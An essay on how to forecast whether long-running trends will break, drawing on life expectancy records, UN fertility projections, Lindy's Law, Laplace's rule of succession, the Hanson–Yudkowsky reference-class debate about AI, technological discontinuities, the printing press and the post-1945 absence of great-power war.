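Life expectancy kept rising even as the causes of the rise changed, which might have been expected to end the trend. *Broken limits to life expectancy* (Oeppen and Vaupel, 2002) tracks the highest female life expectancy in any country for each year since 1840. This record rose from a little over 45 years in Sweden to almost 85 in Japan, a gain of about three months per year for 160 years. A straight line explains 99 percent of the variation in the record.

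Experts published a series of ceilings on life expectancy between 1928 and 1990, and life expectancy passed them an average of five years after publication. In 1928, when American life expectancy was about 57, Louis Dublin estimated the lowest death rate achievable at each age "in the light of present knowledge" and concluded that life expectancy could not exceed 64.75 years. According to Oeppen and Vaupel, non-Maori women in New Zealand had already passed his ceiling in 1921. In 1990, Jay Olshansky and colleagues wrote that people aged 50 should not expect more than 35 further years unless major breakthroughs occurred in controlling aging. Japanese women passed that limit in 1996.

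Dublin knew much more about causes of death than someone extending a line, but he calculated only what existing knowledge could achieve. The trend depended on people finding new ways to prevent deaths and on other countries adopting them. Most of the gain in life expectancy came from fewer deaths among the young before 1950 and among people over 65 afterwards. A Japanese woman of 65 could expect to live 13 more years in 1950 and 22 more by about 2000. *Demographic perspectives on the rise of longevity* (Vaupel, Villavicencio and Bergeron-Boucher, 2021) describes this as a shift in progress from infectious to chronic diseases. In Sweden, the yearly risk of death at age 85 fell little before 1950, but for women it then fell from about 17 percent to 7 percent by 2018.

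So studying a mechanism too narrowly can be worse than not studying it at all. Treating the search for new treatments and better living conditions as the mechanism would have been more accurate, even though nobody could say what the next improvement would be.

The choice of measure also made the line straighter. When the leading country slowed down, another could take over the record, but progress within individual countries was much more uneven. American women's life expectancy was ten years below the record in 1900, less than one year below it in 1950 and about five years below it in 2000. Anyone planning American pensions would have had to forecast this gap as well as the record.

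### Whether the line is bending

Vallin and Meslé (2010), in *Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?*, objected that the single straight line was actually several. After they removed unreliable data, the record rose by 0.32 years per year from 1885 to 1960, mainly through progress against infectious diseases, and by 0.23 since 1960, mainly through progress against heart disease. A forecast that extended the faster rate from 1960 would have been about five years too high by 2017. Vaupel and colleagues reply that the rate since 1960 matches the average since 1840, which is true but doesn't answer the objection that the pace changed when the main source of progress changed.

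Vaupel and colleagues also say that the trend has continued to the present, with Japanese women's life expectancy at more than 87 years in 2017. But that is perhaps three years higher than around 2000, and the old slope would have added about four.

More recent studies have found clearer signs of slowing. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, an article from the longevity organization Lifespan.io, covers a 2024 paper in which Olshansky and colleagues found that gains had slowed markedly since 1990 in the eight countries with the highest life expectancy. Each further year is also harder to gain. Raising women's life expectancy from 88 to 89 would require death rates to fall by about 20 percent. Aubrey de Grey, who works on reversing aging, accepted these findings but objected to the paper's title, which describes radical life extension this century as "implausible". He said the paper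 gave no reason to think that medical breakthroughs against aging were implausible. Dublin's ceiling had the same weakness, but Olshansky can cite three decades of slower gains, whereas Dublin announced his ceiling while life expectancy was still rising at full speed.

*Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) studies life expectancy by year of birth in 23 rich countries. This measure follows the same people through their lives, whereas the usual one combines the death rates of a single year. In the leading countries, life expectancy rose by 0.46 years with each successive birth year from 1900 to 1938. For people born from 1939 to 2000, the paper's six forecasting methods give gains that are 37 to 52 percent smaller.

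Most of these people are still alive, so the result depends on forecasts. When Andrade and colleagues tested the forecasting methods on people born between 1919 and 1938, some were too pessimistic. Depending on the method, an error of that size could explain 13 to 79 percent of the gap between the forecasts and the old trend in the leading countries, so the size of the slowdown is quite uncertain. But in Switzerland, one of the leading countries, 70 percent of the slowdown comes from ages under 20, where the deaths have already been counted. Gains from saving children's lives have mostly run out because few children now die.

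*Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) found that the slowdown in Western Europe was much worse in some regions than others. In the tenth of regions with the lowest male life expectancy, yearly gains fell from 129 days in the 1990s to 59 in the 2010s, while in the top tenth they fell only from 90 to 77. The slowdown was closely linked to deaths between the ages of 55 and 74, which became more common in large parts of Germany and France. This doesn't look like a biological limit. The paper calls gains in the leading regions "remarkably stable", but that seems generous for women, whose gains there fell from 60 days to 44.

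A forecaster today should probably expect life expectancy to rise by less than a quarter of a year per year over the next few decades. The case for a ceiling on life expectancy is much weaker than the case for slower gains.

### Predicting a bend without a cause

UN demographers have made a similar mistake with falling birth rates. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, compares a series of UN projections with actual birth rates in countries where they were declining. The UN kept forecasting that the decline was about to level off, but birth rates kept falling at about the same pace. South Korea's may have levelled off last year, but Colombia's and Chile's were still falling.

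A decline in births has to stop eventually, since the number can't go below zero, but that limit is little help in forecasting the next ten years if a country is still far from it. Couples don't choose how many children to have in order to keep the population constant, so there is no obvious reason for families to settle at about 2.1 children, the number that would do so in the long run. English wages did have something holding them near a fixed level, because population growth pushed them back down whenever they rose. Without a similar force on births, or some other reason for the decline to slow, extending the decline would have been the better forecast.

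### Alexander's argument about S-curves

Alexander uses the UN projections to argue more generally that knowing a trend will eventually flatten gives no reason to expect it to flatten now. The argument answers a common response to rapidly rising graphs of AI capabilities, which is that every exponential eventually flattens into an S-curve. The World Energy Outlook repeatedly forecast that the growth of solar power would level off, but solar power kept growing. In early 2026 a team from Wharton, the business school, fitted several curves to measurements of AI capabilities by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. The team predicted a slowdown, but the next model to come out beat their forecast.

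He thinks the best way to date a bend is to understand the process. Engineers could work out the top speed of a type of jet engine, and economists could work out whether any government would pay to develop a faster one. For a process that nobody understands, Alexander recommends Lindy's Law, which says that a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. In the version he uses, a trend that has lasted t years has a probability of

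t / (t + s)

of lasting another s years. If rapid AI progress began in 2019 and has lasted seven years, the chance that it continues for at least two more is 7/9, or 78 percent. The chance that it ends sooner is 22 percent.

His main point is right, but he picked his examples because forecasters had predicted the bend too early, so the examples can't show how often such forecasts are wrong. He also mentions the airspeed record, which did stop rising.

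The Lindy rule is also hard to apply to the trends above, because its estimate depends on when a trend began. In 2002, record life expectancy had been rising steadily for about 160 years, which implies an 11 percent chance that the trend would end within 20 years. If the current trend began in 1960, as Vallin and Meslé's analysis suggests, the chance is 32 percent. The right starting date can't be determined from the data alone, so forecasters have to choose one.

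English wages had been flat since at least 1250, so in 1798 the rule would have given an 11 percent chance of a break within 70 years. If the acceleration in world population had lasted since the time of Christ, the rule would have given about a half percent chance in 1960 that it would end within a decade. Both trends ended within those periods. Alexander could fairly reply that the rule is only for cases of complete ignorance, and that people knew a good deal about both trends.

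The rule also assumes that the forecaster comes across the trend at a random point in its life. That assumption fails when the forecaster is asking whether the trend will last because a powerful new technology has just appeared. The technology is a reason to think a break is more likely than usual, unless the trend has already survived similar technologies.

### Questions to ask about the mechanism

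A forecaster who knows something about the causes can usually do better than a general rule by asking four questions.

1. *Is the trend self-correcting?* English wages were, to some extent. Even the Black Death moved them only temporarily. With a trend like this, the size of the new technology matters less than whether it weakens the force that brings the trend back.
2. *Do new causes take over as old ones run out?* In record life expectancy they did, as progress at older ages replaced progress among the young. The forecaster should check whether the next cause is already having an effect and how fast it works, since progress against heart disease raised life expectancy more slowly than progress against infections had.
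3. *Is there a bound, and how close is it?* For Swiss people born between 1900 and 1938, falling death rates under age five added 0.24 years of life expectancy with each birth year. For those born later they added 0.07, because there were few such deaths left to prevent. Birth rates also have a bound at zero, but a country with 1.5 children per woman and a decline of 0.05 a year would take 30 years to reach it.
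4. *Does the trend depend on something that the technology replaces?* English wages depended on land. As industry grew, less of the country's output came from land, and the population could grow almost four times as fast without lowering wages.

The answers can conflict. English wages were self-correcting, which was a reason to extrapolate, but the correction worked only because land was scarce and important. In a case like this, the forecast should be based on the answer to the fourth question, because a technology that replaces the scarce input also weakens the correction.

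## Choosing precedents and counting how often trends broke

Someone who can't tell what sustains a trend can still ask how often similar trends broke in similar circumstances. This is an example of the outside view, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky recommended because people who plan from the details of their own project tend to be too optimistic. Kahneman's example was a team he belonged to that was designing a school curriculum. The team expected to finish within two and a half years, but Kahneman then asked a colleague who had watched many such teams how they had fared. The colleague recalled that about 40 percent had given up and the rest had taken at least seven years, and Kahneman's team ended up taking eight.

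The outside view works well for curricula because many teams have attempted much the same task and people know how long they took. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo wrote in 1993 that the comparison cases should be "similar in relevant respects to the present one". With a new technology, most of the difficulty is in deciding which respects are relevant.

### One case, many classes

A sixty-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons belongs to the classes of sixty-year-old men, smokers and marathon runners, and each has a different death rate. The reference class problem is that no statistic determines which rate is his. Taking the narrowest class doesn't help, because a class defined by everything about him contains nobody else. Defining probability as a frequency leads to this problem, and the philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the other main accounts of probability do too, at least those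 that people can use to decide what to expect.

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, show that statistical tools can greatly reduce the reference class problem for someone making many predictions at once, such as an insurer with a million customers. These tools can't solve it for a single case, which is all a forecaster has when asking what one new general-purpose technology will do.

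### The rule of succession

Suppose a forecaster counts five general-purpose technologies, finds that none of them caused lasting mass unemployment, and wants the chance that the sixth will. Zero divided by five is zero, which is far too confident. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gives a more sensible answer. If an outcome occurred in k of n cases, its probability in the next case is

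(k + 1) / (n + 2)

which here is 1/7, or 14 percent.

The rule assumes that every technology has the same unknown chance p of causing mass unemployment, and that before anyone looks at the record, all values of p from 0 to 1 are equally likely. The probability of five technologies in a row without mass unemployment is (1 − p)^5, so the record makes low values of p more plausible. The forecast is the average of p after weighting each value by that probability. With both integrals running from 0 to 1, this is

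∫ p(1 − p)^5 dp / ∫ (1 − p)^5 dp = (1/42) / (1/6) = 1/7

The effect is the same as adding two imaginary cases to the record, one with mass unemployment and one without.

The arithmetic is easy, but the answer depends heavily on what the forecaster counts. The counts below are only illustrative.

| Class | Cases | Cases with the outcome | Chance for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major labor-saving machines | 20 | 0 | 5% |
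| General-purpose technologies | 5 | 0 | 14% |
| The same five, plus engines replacing working horses | 6 | 1 | 25% |
| General-purpose technologies that do mental work | 1 | 0 | 33% |
| Technologies that can do most human jobs | 0 | 0 | 50% |

Each of these classes is defensible, and the forecast ranges from 5 to 50 percent even when everyone agrees about what happened in the past. The 50 percent in the last row is based on no evidence, because the rule gives that figure for any yes-or-no question before the first case. A forecaster who instead started with a one-in-ten chance, weighted as ten imaginary cases, would get 1/15, or 7 percent, from the same five technologies.

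The rule gives a different answer if we count years instead of technologies. After 250 years without lasting mass unemployment, the chance that it will start within the next 20 years is about 7 percent. Lindy's Law gives almost exactly the same figure because the two rules make nearly the same assumption.

The rule also assumes that the cases are independent. Steam, electricity and computing spread through many of the same countries, with overlapping laws and labor markets, so five technologies may provide fewer than five independent tests. People argue most about the assumption that the next technology is as likely to cause the outcome as the earlier ones were.

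### Hanson and Yudkowsky on things that are new

In 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued about whether an unprecedented technology has a usable reference class. In *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), Hanson used the growth transitions he had studied in the 1990s as his reference class. He counted four: animal brains, humans, farming and industry.

Hanson used past transitions to forecast both when the next one would come and who would gain from it. Early adopters' advantage over everyone else seemed to have shrunk each time. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but didn't gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe, and Hanson's explanation was that people shared information more easily and depended on each other more. He therefore expected the next transition to produce moderate inequality, and didn't expect an AI in somebody's basement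 to take over the world.

Hanson expected people to reply that AI was an exception. People had said the same about internet companies during the dotcom boom. The best argument for his position is that forecasters need a discipline that doesn't depend on how convincing the details feel, because nearly everyone thinks their own case is special and errors accumulate quickly in long chains of detailed reasoning.

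Yudkowsky answered with an invented dialogue, *The Outside View's Domain* (Yudkowsky, 2008). In it, Plato argues that waking comes from sleep and sleep from waking, so the living must come from the dead. His opponent objects that dying is not much like falling asleep. Plato accuses him of making excuses, like a software manager who insists that his project won't run late as the others did. The opponent then asks why life should resemble the cycle of sleep rather than a candle, which burns out and doesn't relight. Two people who each find a different reference class self-evident have no way to persuade each other, but they might find something to test if they argued about what happens inside a living thing.

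Yudkowsky accepted that the outside view is better for textbooks and Christmas shopping, where the cases share their causes. He also pointed out that engineers knew which rocket designs would reach the moon before any rocket had done so, because they understood the parts. Problems are hard when the causes are new and nobody understands the parts well. For these, Yudkowsky recommended in *The Weak Inside View* (2008) reasoning about causes but drawing only rough conclusions, and only where the arguments strongly favor one side.

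His example was Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power. In 2008 he wouldn't have bet against someone who extended it to 2015. But the trend had been produced by human engineers, who all think at about the same speed. He thought progress ought to speed up if better-designed minds running a million times faster replaced them, though he couldn't say by how much. Extending the old trend past that point would mean assuming that the engineers' thinking speed had no effect on the rate of progress.

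Yudkowsky asked how surprised Hanson would be if his series of growth modes didn't continue. Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half. He also agreed that long-run trends are only weak evidence of what is coming. But he objected that Yudkowsky relied on concepts he had developed himself, which nobody had tested on a range of other events, whereas economists had used theirs many times. Hanson thought their largest disagreement was over whether a single AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He gave this a chance of less than 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky gave it more than 10 percent.

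Yudkowsky seems right that animal brains and farming are too unlike each other for us to infer much about a third thing from them. Four cases with four different causes make a weak reference class, and Hanson nearly concedes this in the odds he gives. But Yudkowsky also wondered how causal reasoning like his had done historically when it conflicted with a simple extrapolation, and he couldn't think of a case. The record of life expectancy forecasts is a reason for caution, since Louis Dublin reasoned from the causes of death and did worse than a straight line would have. Hanson and Yudkowsky also thought mainly of two routes to machine intelligence, programming it by hand and copying human brains, but today's systems came from training large networks on data.

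Two years later, *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010) named the problem "reference class tennis". One commenter had classed the idea of an intelligence explosion with beliefs in a coming new world, which had allegedly never come true. Hanson had classed it with growth transitions, which implied that a new one was perhaps overdue.

Hanson later used a different reference class. In a conversation that AI Impacts summarized, he said the AI boom of the time didn't look different from earlier ones, and that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. Both forecasts can be true, because something other than AI might cause the next growth transition. But someone who wanted a date for AI would get very different impressions from the two classes. The boom Hanson was discussing has since gone much further than the earlier ones.

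### What people call the outside view

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, thinks the term “outside view” now causes confusion. *Taboo “Outside View”* (Kokotajlo, 2021) lists methods he had heard people call outside views. They include counting cases in a reference class, extrapolating a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts or markets, correcting for a suspected bias and distrusting any claim that sounds like science fiction. One well-known model of when advanced AI will arrive appears on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views. He guesses that only about 20 percent of uses of the term involve a reference class.

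Kokotajlo likes all of these methods in the right place. He objects that the evidence for the outside view comes from reference classes with many closely similar cases, but people use it to justify the other methods too. Someone who says that catastrophe is unlikely "on the outside view" may have a dataset, or may only find the idea weird. He recommends that people drop the term and say which method they are using. He would call a comparison with a few loosely similar cases an analogy.

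A reviewer on the same forum replied that misuse is no reason to give up a word, since people also misuse "truth" and "capitalism", and that asking what someone means would be enough. Another commenter still found the distinction useful, because some arguments look for patterns across cases while others trace causes within one. That difference is real, but Kokotajlo's advice is easy to follow and would have helped in 2008. If Hanson had called his four transitions an analogy, people would have expected about as much from them as he did.

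### Counting jumps in technology

Kokotajlo also worked on the most thorough attempt to count how often technological trends jump, an AI Impacts study of 38 trends in 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs. The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. They called a jump robust if they judged by eye that the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to be a real departure from it. Ten events produced robust jumps of more than 100 years.

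| Event | Measure | Years of progress gained |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2600 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* steamship, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First nonstop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
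| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Some of these jumps depend on the choice of measure or curve. The first Atlantic cable took 16 hours to carry a 98-word message, so a ship was still faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of an accelerating curve that fits the navy's ships better. Planes had been improving steadily and getting faster for years before the flight of 1919, but they couldn't set an Atlantic record until one could fly the whole way.

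Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one large robust jump. This share is not a good estimate of the chance that an arbitrary trend will have one, because AI Impacts went looking for jumps. It started from famous inventions and from suggestions the public submitted for a bounty, then chose measures for which it could find data. AI Impacts acknowledges this bias and calls its figures a loose upper bound. Even that bound is uncertain, because AI Impacts followed some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside that period.

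The estimate also depends on whether one counts trends, data points or years. Large robust jumps made up 1.4 percent of new data points, and an average trend had about one such jump per thousand years. At that rate, a given trend would have about a 5 percent chance of a jump over the next fifty years, whereas counting whole trends gives 32 percent.

The survey is even less useful as a base rate for social trends, because it contains few of them. Most of its measures describe a product or a physical quantity. Thirteen of the 16 trends in features of products, such as the size of ships, had a jump of at least ten years. AI Impacts put eight trends in less common categories, which include everything about whole industries or society at large. Only one of those eight, apparently book production, had such a jump. The numbers are small, but the difference makes sense, because an engineer can choose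 to build an enormous ship, while a social trend such as the number of deaths from syphilis isn't under any one person's control.

Jumps in the survey often came with a sharp change in the rate of progress. By a quick count, 15 of the 38 trends had such a change at some point, and in 14 of these a change coincided with a jump. If that holds more widely, a jump is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, at least in the technology.

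### The printing press

The Reformation shows how a carefully chosen set of precedents can mislead. Suppose a forecaster in 1517, when Martin Luther published his Ninety-five Theses against abuses in the Church, had asked whether this protest would split western Christianity. She could have counted four earlier movements. Crusaders and inquisitors had destroyed the Cathars in southern France. The Waldensians survived mainly in remote Alpine valleys, and the English crown had driven the Lollards underground. The Hussites had defeated several crusading armies and won legal recognition, but only in the Czech lands.

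None of the four earlier movements had spread across Europe, so the rule of succession gives a chance of 1/6, or 17 percent, that Luther's would. If the forecaster had asked whether it would win legal recognition somewhere, the rule would have given 2/6, because one of the four had. Luther's movement did spread across Europe, but one surprising outcome doesn't show that a forecast of 17 percent was wrong. She still had a good reason to go higher, because all four earlier movements had grown up when people copied texts by hand, and by 1500, 60 of the 100 largest cities in Europe had a printing press. Luther's thirty publications sold over 300,000 copies between 1517 and 1520.

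*Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2012) tested whether the printing press helped cause European cities to become Protestant. Its data include whether each city had a press by 1500 and whether it was Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600. In the raw data, cities with a press were somewhat less likely to become Protestant. That comparison is misleading because printers went to large cities, which differed from small ones in many other ways. Cities that already had more readers might also have been more receptive to both printers and Luther's ideas.

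Rubin therefore used each city's distance from Mainz, where Johann Gutenberg invented the press around 1450. Printing spread outward from Mainz, so nearby cities were more likely to get a press early for reasons unrelated to their religion. If distance from Mainz affected religion only through printing, he could use it to isolate the effect of the press. He also controlled for distance to Wittenberg and Zürich, where the reformers Luther and Huldrych Zwingli were based, and for population, universities, bishops and political independence.

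By this method, having a press by 1500 made a city 52 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1530, 44 points in 1560 and 29 points in 1600. In the version published in 2014, Rubin estimates the effect in 1600 at 29 points or more. Rubin thinks the effect weakened because politics came to matter more and presses spread to more places.

The direction of the effect is believable because carrying books was expensive. Texts spread mostly when local printers reprinted them, so a city without a press nearby would have seen fewer of Luther's pamphlets. The size of the effect is less certain, since the estimate depends on the assumption about Mainz and differs greatly from the raw comparison. The estimate also compares cities with and without a press in a Europe that had printing, so it can't show whether the Reformation would have failed without printing. Rubin doesn't think printing was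 the only cause. The Ottoman advance also pushed the pope and the emperor into concessions that earlier reformers never got.

The press also affected cities' growth. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, found that cities where printers set up in the 1400s grew 60 percent faster between 1500 and 1600 than otherwise similar cities. The cities with printers had shown no growth advantage before, and the result held when he used distance from Mainz as Rubin did.

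Yet economists have found almost no trace of printing in national income or productivity. LISNews' *Information technology and economic change*, an excerpt about Dittmar's research, compares this with the long period when computers had no visible effect on American productivity figures. One plausible reason is that the affected cities were a small part of the economy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tenth of a country's people live in cities with presses, and that these cities grow by 32 percent in a century while similar cities without presses grow by 20 percent. Even if none of the extra residents had moved from elsewhere in the country, income per head might not change at all, and total output would be only about 1 percent higher after a hundred years, which is too small a difference for historians to detect in the records.

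The printing press was a break for religion, a smaller but measurable one for cities, and a barely detectable one for national income. Dittmar, in VoxEU's *Information technology and economic change*, calls it arguably the closest historical parallel to the internet. Anyone who uses that parallel still has to specify which outcome they are forecasting, because the press is a precedent for upheaval in some outcomes and for hardly any change in others.

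A past case is a good precedent when the causes of its outcome are also present in the new case. The four earlier movements resembled Luther's in their complaints and their enemies, so a forecaster would have grouped them together. But they had failed partly because the authorities could suppress them by stopping a few preachers and destroying a few manuscripts. Suppression was much harder once printers in many cities were producing pamphlets by the thousand. The forecaster would have learned more by asking how the authorities had stopped each movement, and whether the same methods would still work, than by adding more failures to the list.

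The same test applies to using the press as a precedent for a later technology. Printing helped Luther partly because many German cities and universities were outside the Church's control, and because reformers came to dominate the presses there. Pettegree and Hall, in *Reformation and the Book*, doubt that the German pattern holds for other countries. Dittmar and Seabold argue on an LSE blog that competition among printers also shaped how people used the technology. If a single government or company controlled a new way of spreading information, the press of the 1520s would therefore be a poor precedent for it, even if the new technology improved cost and speed as much as the press did.

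## When the event is rare: war after nuclear weapons

Counting precedents is harder still when the outcome is rare. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and the great powers have not fought a full-scale war with each other since they acquired large nuclear arsenals. To estimate the chance of such a war, a forecaster can use only the nuclear era, which has the right conditions but no cases, or include earlier centuries, which had many great-power wars but no nuclear weapons. The longer record gives a usable base rate only if nuclear weapons did not change the causes of war, and many people think they did.

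### The size of the jump

In 1940, nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT. By 1945 the best explosive was 4,500 times as powerful, and by 1960, 5 million times (Grace, 2015, *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*). The usual estimate that nuclear weapons equaled 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate assumes exponential improvement since gunpowder. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* also tried a linear trend and an exponential trend that excluded gunpowder, and both gave more than 3,000 years.

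The first nuclear weapons may have brought no jump in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, each additional early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, while TNT had cost about $10,400 a ton in 1920. The comparison is rough because the TNT price excludes the other parts of a conventional bomb. Still, it suggests that the change in 1945 was more in how much destruction one aircraft could carry than in how much a government could afford.

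### Clauset's test

The historian John Lewis Gaddis called the absence of war between major powers since 1945 the "long peace". In 2018 the computer scientist Aaron Clauset asked whether the wars since then look different from what we would expect if nothing had changed. His data cover 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths.

Clauset's model goes back to the physicist Lewis Fry Richardson, and *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) describes it in full. In the model, both before and after 1945, new wars start at a constant average rate of one every 1.91 years, and the size of each war is drawn at random from the same distribution, in which most wars are small and a few are enormous.

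Clauset called a war large if it was in the top quarter by size, which meant at least 26,625 battle deaths.

| Period | Large wars | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 only | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

He then kept the real starting dates, gave every war a size drawn at random from the historical list, and repeated this many times. About 62 percent of the simulated histories contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. He also extended the low postwar rate into the future to see when luck could no longer plausibly explain it. University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018) reports that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend. Even with no large wars anywhere after 2003, that date would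 come only a few decades sooner.

Clauset found only that the record of wars is too short to tell whether anything changed, and he says his test was probably weak because there have been so few large wars. He does think the result limits how much the world's overall risk of large wars can have fallen. In an interview with the science magazine Nautilus, he called himself an optimist and said alliances, trade and democracy may be reducing the risk.

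The 62 percent figure also doesn't quite fit the question about nuclear weapons, because it counts a quiet period anywhere in the 181 years. Someone who thinks nuclear weapons prevent war has a reason from outside the data to single out the years after 1945. If 24 large wars were spread at random across the whole period, the chance of five or fewer in the last 64 years would be about 10 percent. That still misses the conventional 5 percent standard, but it is much more suggestive than 62 percent.

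A bigger problem is that Clauset counted wars between any two states, including many that nobody expected nuclear weapons to prevent. He suggests that more war in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia may have offset peace among the European powers. If so, the world total could look stable even though the risk of great-power war had fallen a great deal.

Other researchers have found a change in much the same data. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, searched for shifts in the size of wars without choosing dates beforehand, and found them around 1910 and 1950, at either end of the world wars. Spagat and van Weezel, in *On the decline of war*, divided battle deaths by world population and could reject the hypothesis of no change for some definitions of a large war. Clauset objects that dividing by population nearly always produces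 a decline because the population has grown so much. Deaths per head is the right measure of a person's chance of dying in a war, but it can fall while wars stay just as frequent and as large.

### What eighty quiet years can show

The calculation is simpler for wars between great powers alone. Suppose they started at an average rate of two per century before 1945. At that rate 80 years should bring 1.6 of them, and if each starts independently of the others, the chance of none is

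e^(−1.6) = 0.20

or about 20 percent. If the risk fell to zero in 1945, the chance of none is 100 percent. The 80 quiet years therefore favor "the risk fell to zero" over "nothing changed" by about five to one. No other hypothesis can beat "nothing changed" by more than that, because none can make the quiet more than 100 percent likely.

Five to one isn't overwhelming evidence. If these are the only two hypotheses, someone who began at even odds should now be 83 percent confident that the risk fell to zero, and someone who began by giving that one chance in ten should be 36 percent confident.

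The odds depend heavily on the assumed rate.

| Great-power wars per century before 1945 | Chance of none in 80 years if nothing changed | Odds for "fell to zero" over "nothing changed" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 2 to 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 5 to 1 |
| 3 | 9% | 11 to 1 |
| 5 | 2% | 55 to 1 |

The historical record is not clear enough to determine which row to use. *On (the Likelihood of) War* (Coulson, 2022) found eight wars with more than a million casualties between 1400 and 2000, or 1.3 per century. But their starting dates were about 44 years apart on average, which gives a rate of 2.3 per century, apparently because the wars were concentrated in the later part of the period. The first rate gives odds of about three to one and the second about six to one. Which wars to count is also debatable, since two of the eight, in Vietnam and Nigeria, came after 1945 and were not between great powers.

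Coulson also found that wars cluster in time. If great-power wars do too, long quiet periods are more common than the formula implies, and the current one is weaker evidence. Uncertainty about the rate has the same effect. If rates of one and three wars per century are equally likely, the chance of 80 years without a great-power war is the average of 45 and 9 percent, or 27 percent, and the odds fall below four to one.

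The strength of the evidence also depends on when the peace between great powers began. Chinese and American troops fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953. If China already counted as a great power, there has been one great-power war in 80 years. At the old rate, we would expect 1.6, so this is almost no evidence of a change.

The quiet years are even less help in deciding whether the risk is zero or merely low. If it fell by 90 percent, to one great-power war every 500 years, the chance of 80 quiet years would be 85 percent. Such a stretch is therefore only 1.2 times as likely if the risk is zero. Yet the lower rate still means an 18 percent chance of a great-power war in the next century, and that war might be nuclear.

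### Deterrence, changing attitudes and luck

The most familiar explanation for the peace is deterrence. In a 1946 speech quoted at the start of the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, said the bomb made the prospect of future war "unendurable". The political scientist Kenneth Waltz later developed the argument. Leaders used to start wars expecting to win quickly with bearable losses, often wrongly. When both sides have nuclear weapons, even a reckless leader can see that he might lose his country if he launches a major attack. Waltz concluded that the slow spread of nuclear weapons might make the world safer.

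Gaddis thought deterrence was an important reason for the peace, but not the only one. He also pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union were far apart and depended little on each other economically, and that satellites let each see what the other was doing.

John Mueller, also a political scientist, thinks nuclear weapons were mostly irrelevant to the absence of another world war. In his view, developed countries were already giving up major war, as they had dueling and slavery. He argues that the First World War turned most Europeans against it, and that the Second happened largely because of Hitler. After that, he thinks, the fear of another war like it was enough to deter countries without nuclear weapons. He compared the extra fear of nuclear war to the difference between jumping from a fifth-floor window and a fiftieth-floor one.

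World War II, the most destructive war in history, began 21 years after the end of World War I, which Mueller says discredited war. He can explain this only by giving Hitler a great deal of the responsibility. Deterrence is also hard to confirm as an explanation, because nobody can observe the wars it prevented. Realist Revolt's *Wrong Guesses* says there is so little evidence of how nuclear weapons affect an adversary's thinking that experts have to rely on hunches. Even supporters of deterrence claim limited effects. Sam Winter-Levy, in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, says that it does not end coercion between states or even the risk of outright war.

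The remaining explanation is luck. If wars came at an average rate of two per century, a peace this long would still happen by chance about one time in five. The three explanations are hard to tell apart from the evidence, because the bomb, the memory of the world war, the United Nations and the division of Europe between two superpowers all arrived within a few years of each other.

These explanations imply different forecasts. If deterrence keeps the peace, the peace should last as long as each side could still strike back after a surprise attack, and a technology that let one side destroy the other's weapons first would be very dangerous. If Mueller is right, changes in weapons matter much less than changes in what people think of war. If the peace was luck, the old base rate of war still applies.

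### Small wars and huge ones

Since great-power wars are so rare, researchers also try to learn about them from smaller conflicts. The Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019) describes how the political scientist Bear Braumoeller did this using conflicts from the last 200 years. He found no long-term decline in how often wars happen or how deadly they are. Countries started fewer conflicts after the Cold War ended, but if nuclear weapons had made governments more cautious about using force in general, the drop should have come about forty years earlier.

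Braumoeller also found no change in the chance that a small war turns into a huge one. He estimated that if people keep fighting 50 wars per century, there is about a 13 percent chance that one in the next hundred years will kill more than 1 percent of the world's population in battle, or roughly a 1 in 360 chance for each war. Small wars can grow this large, he argues, because leaders hate to lose and take a series of steps that each look reasonable but can end in a catastrophe nobody intended.

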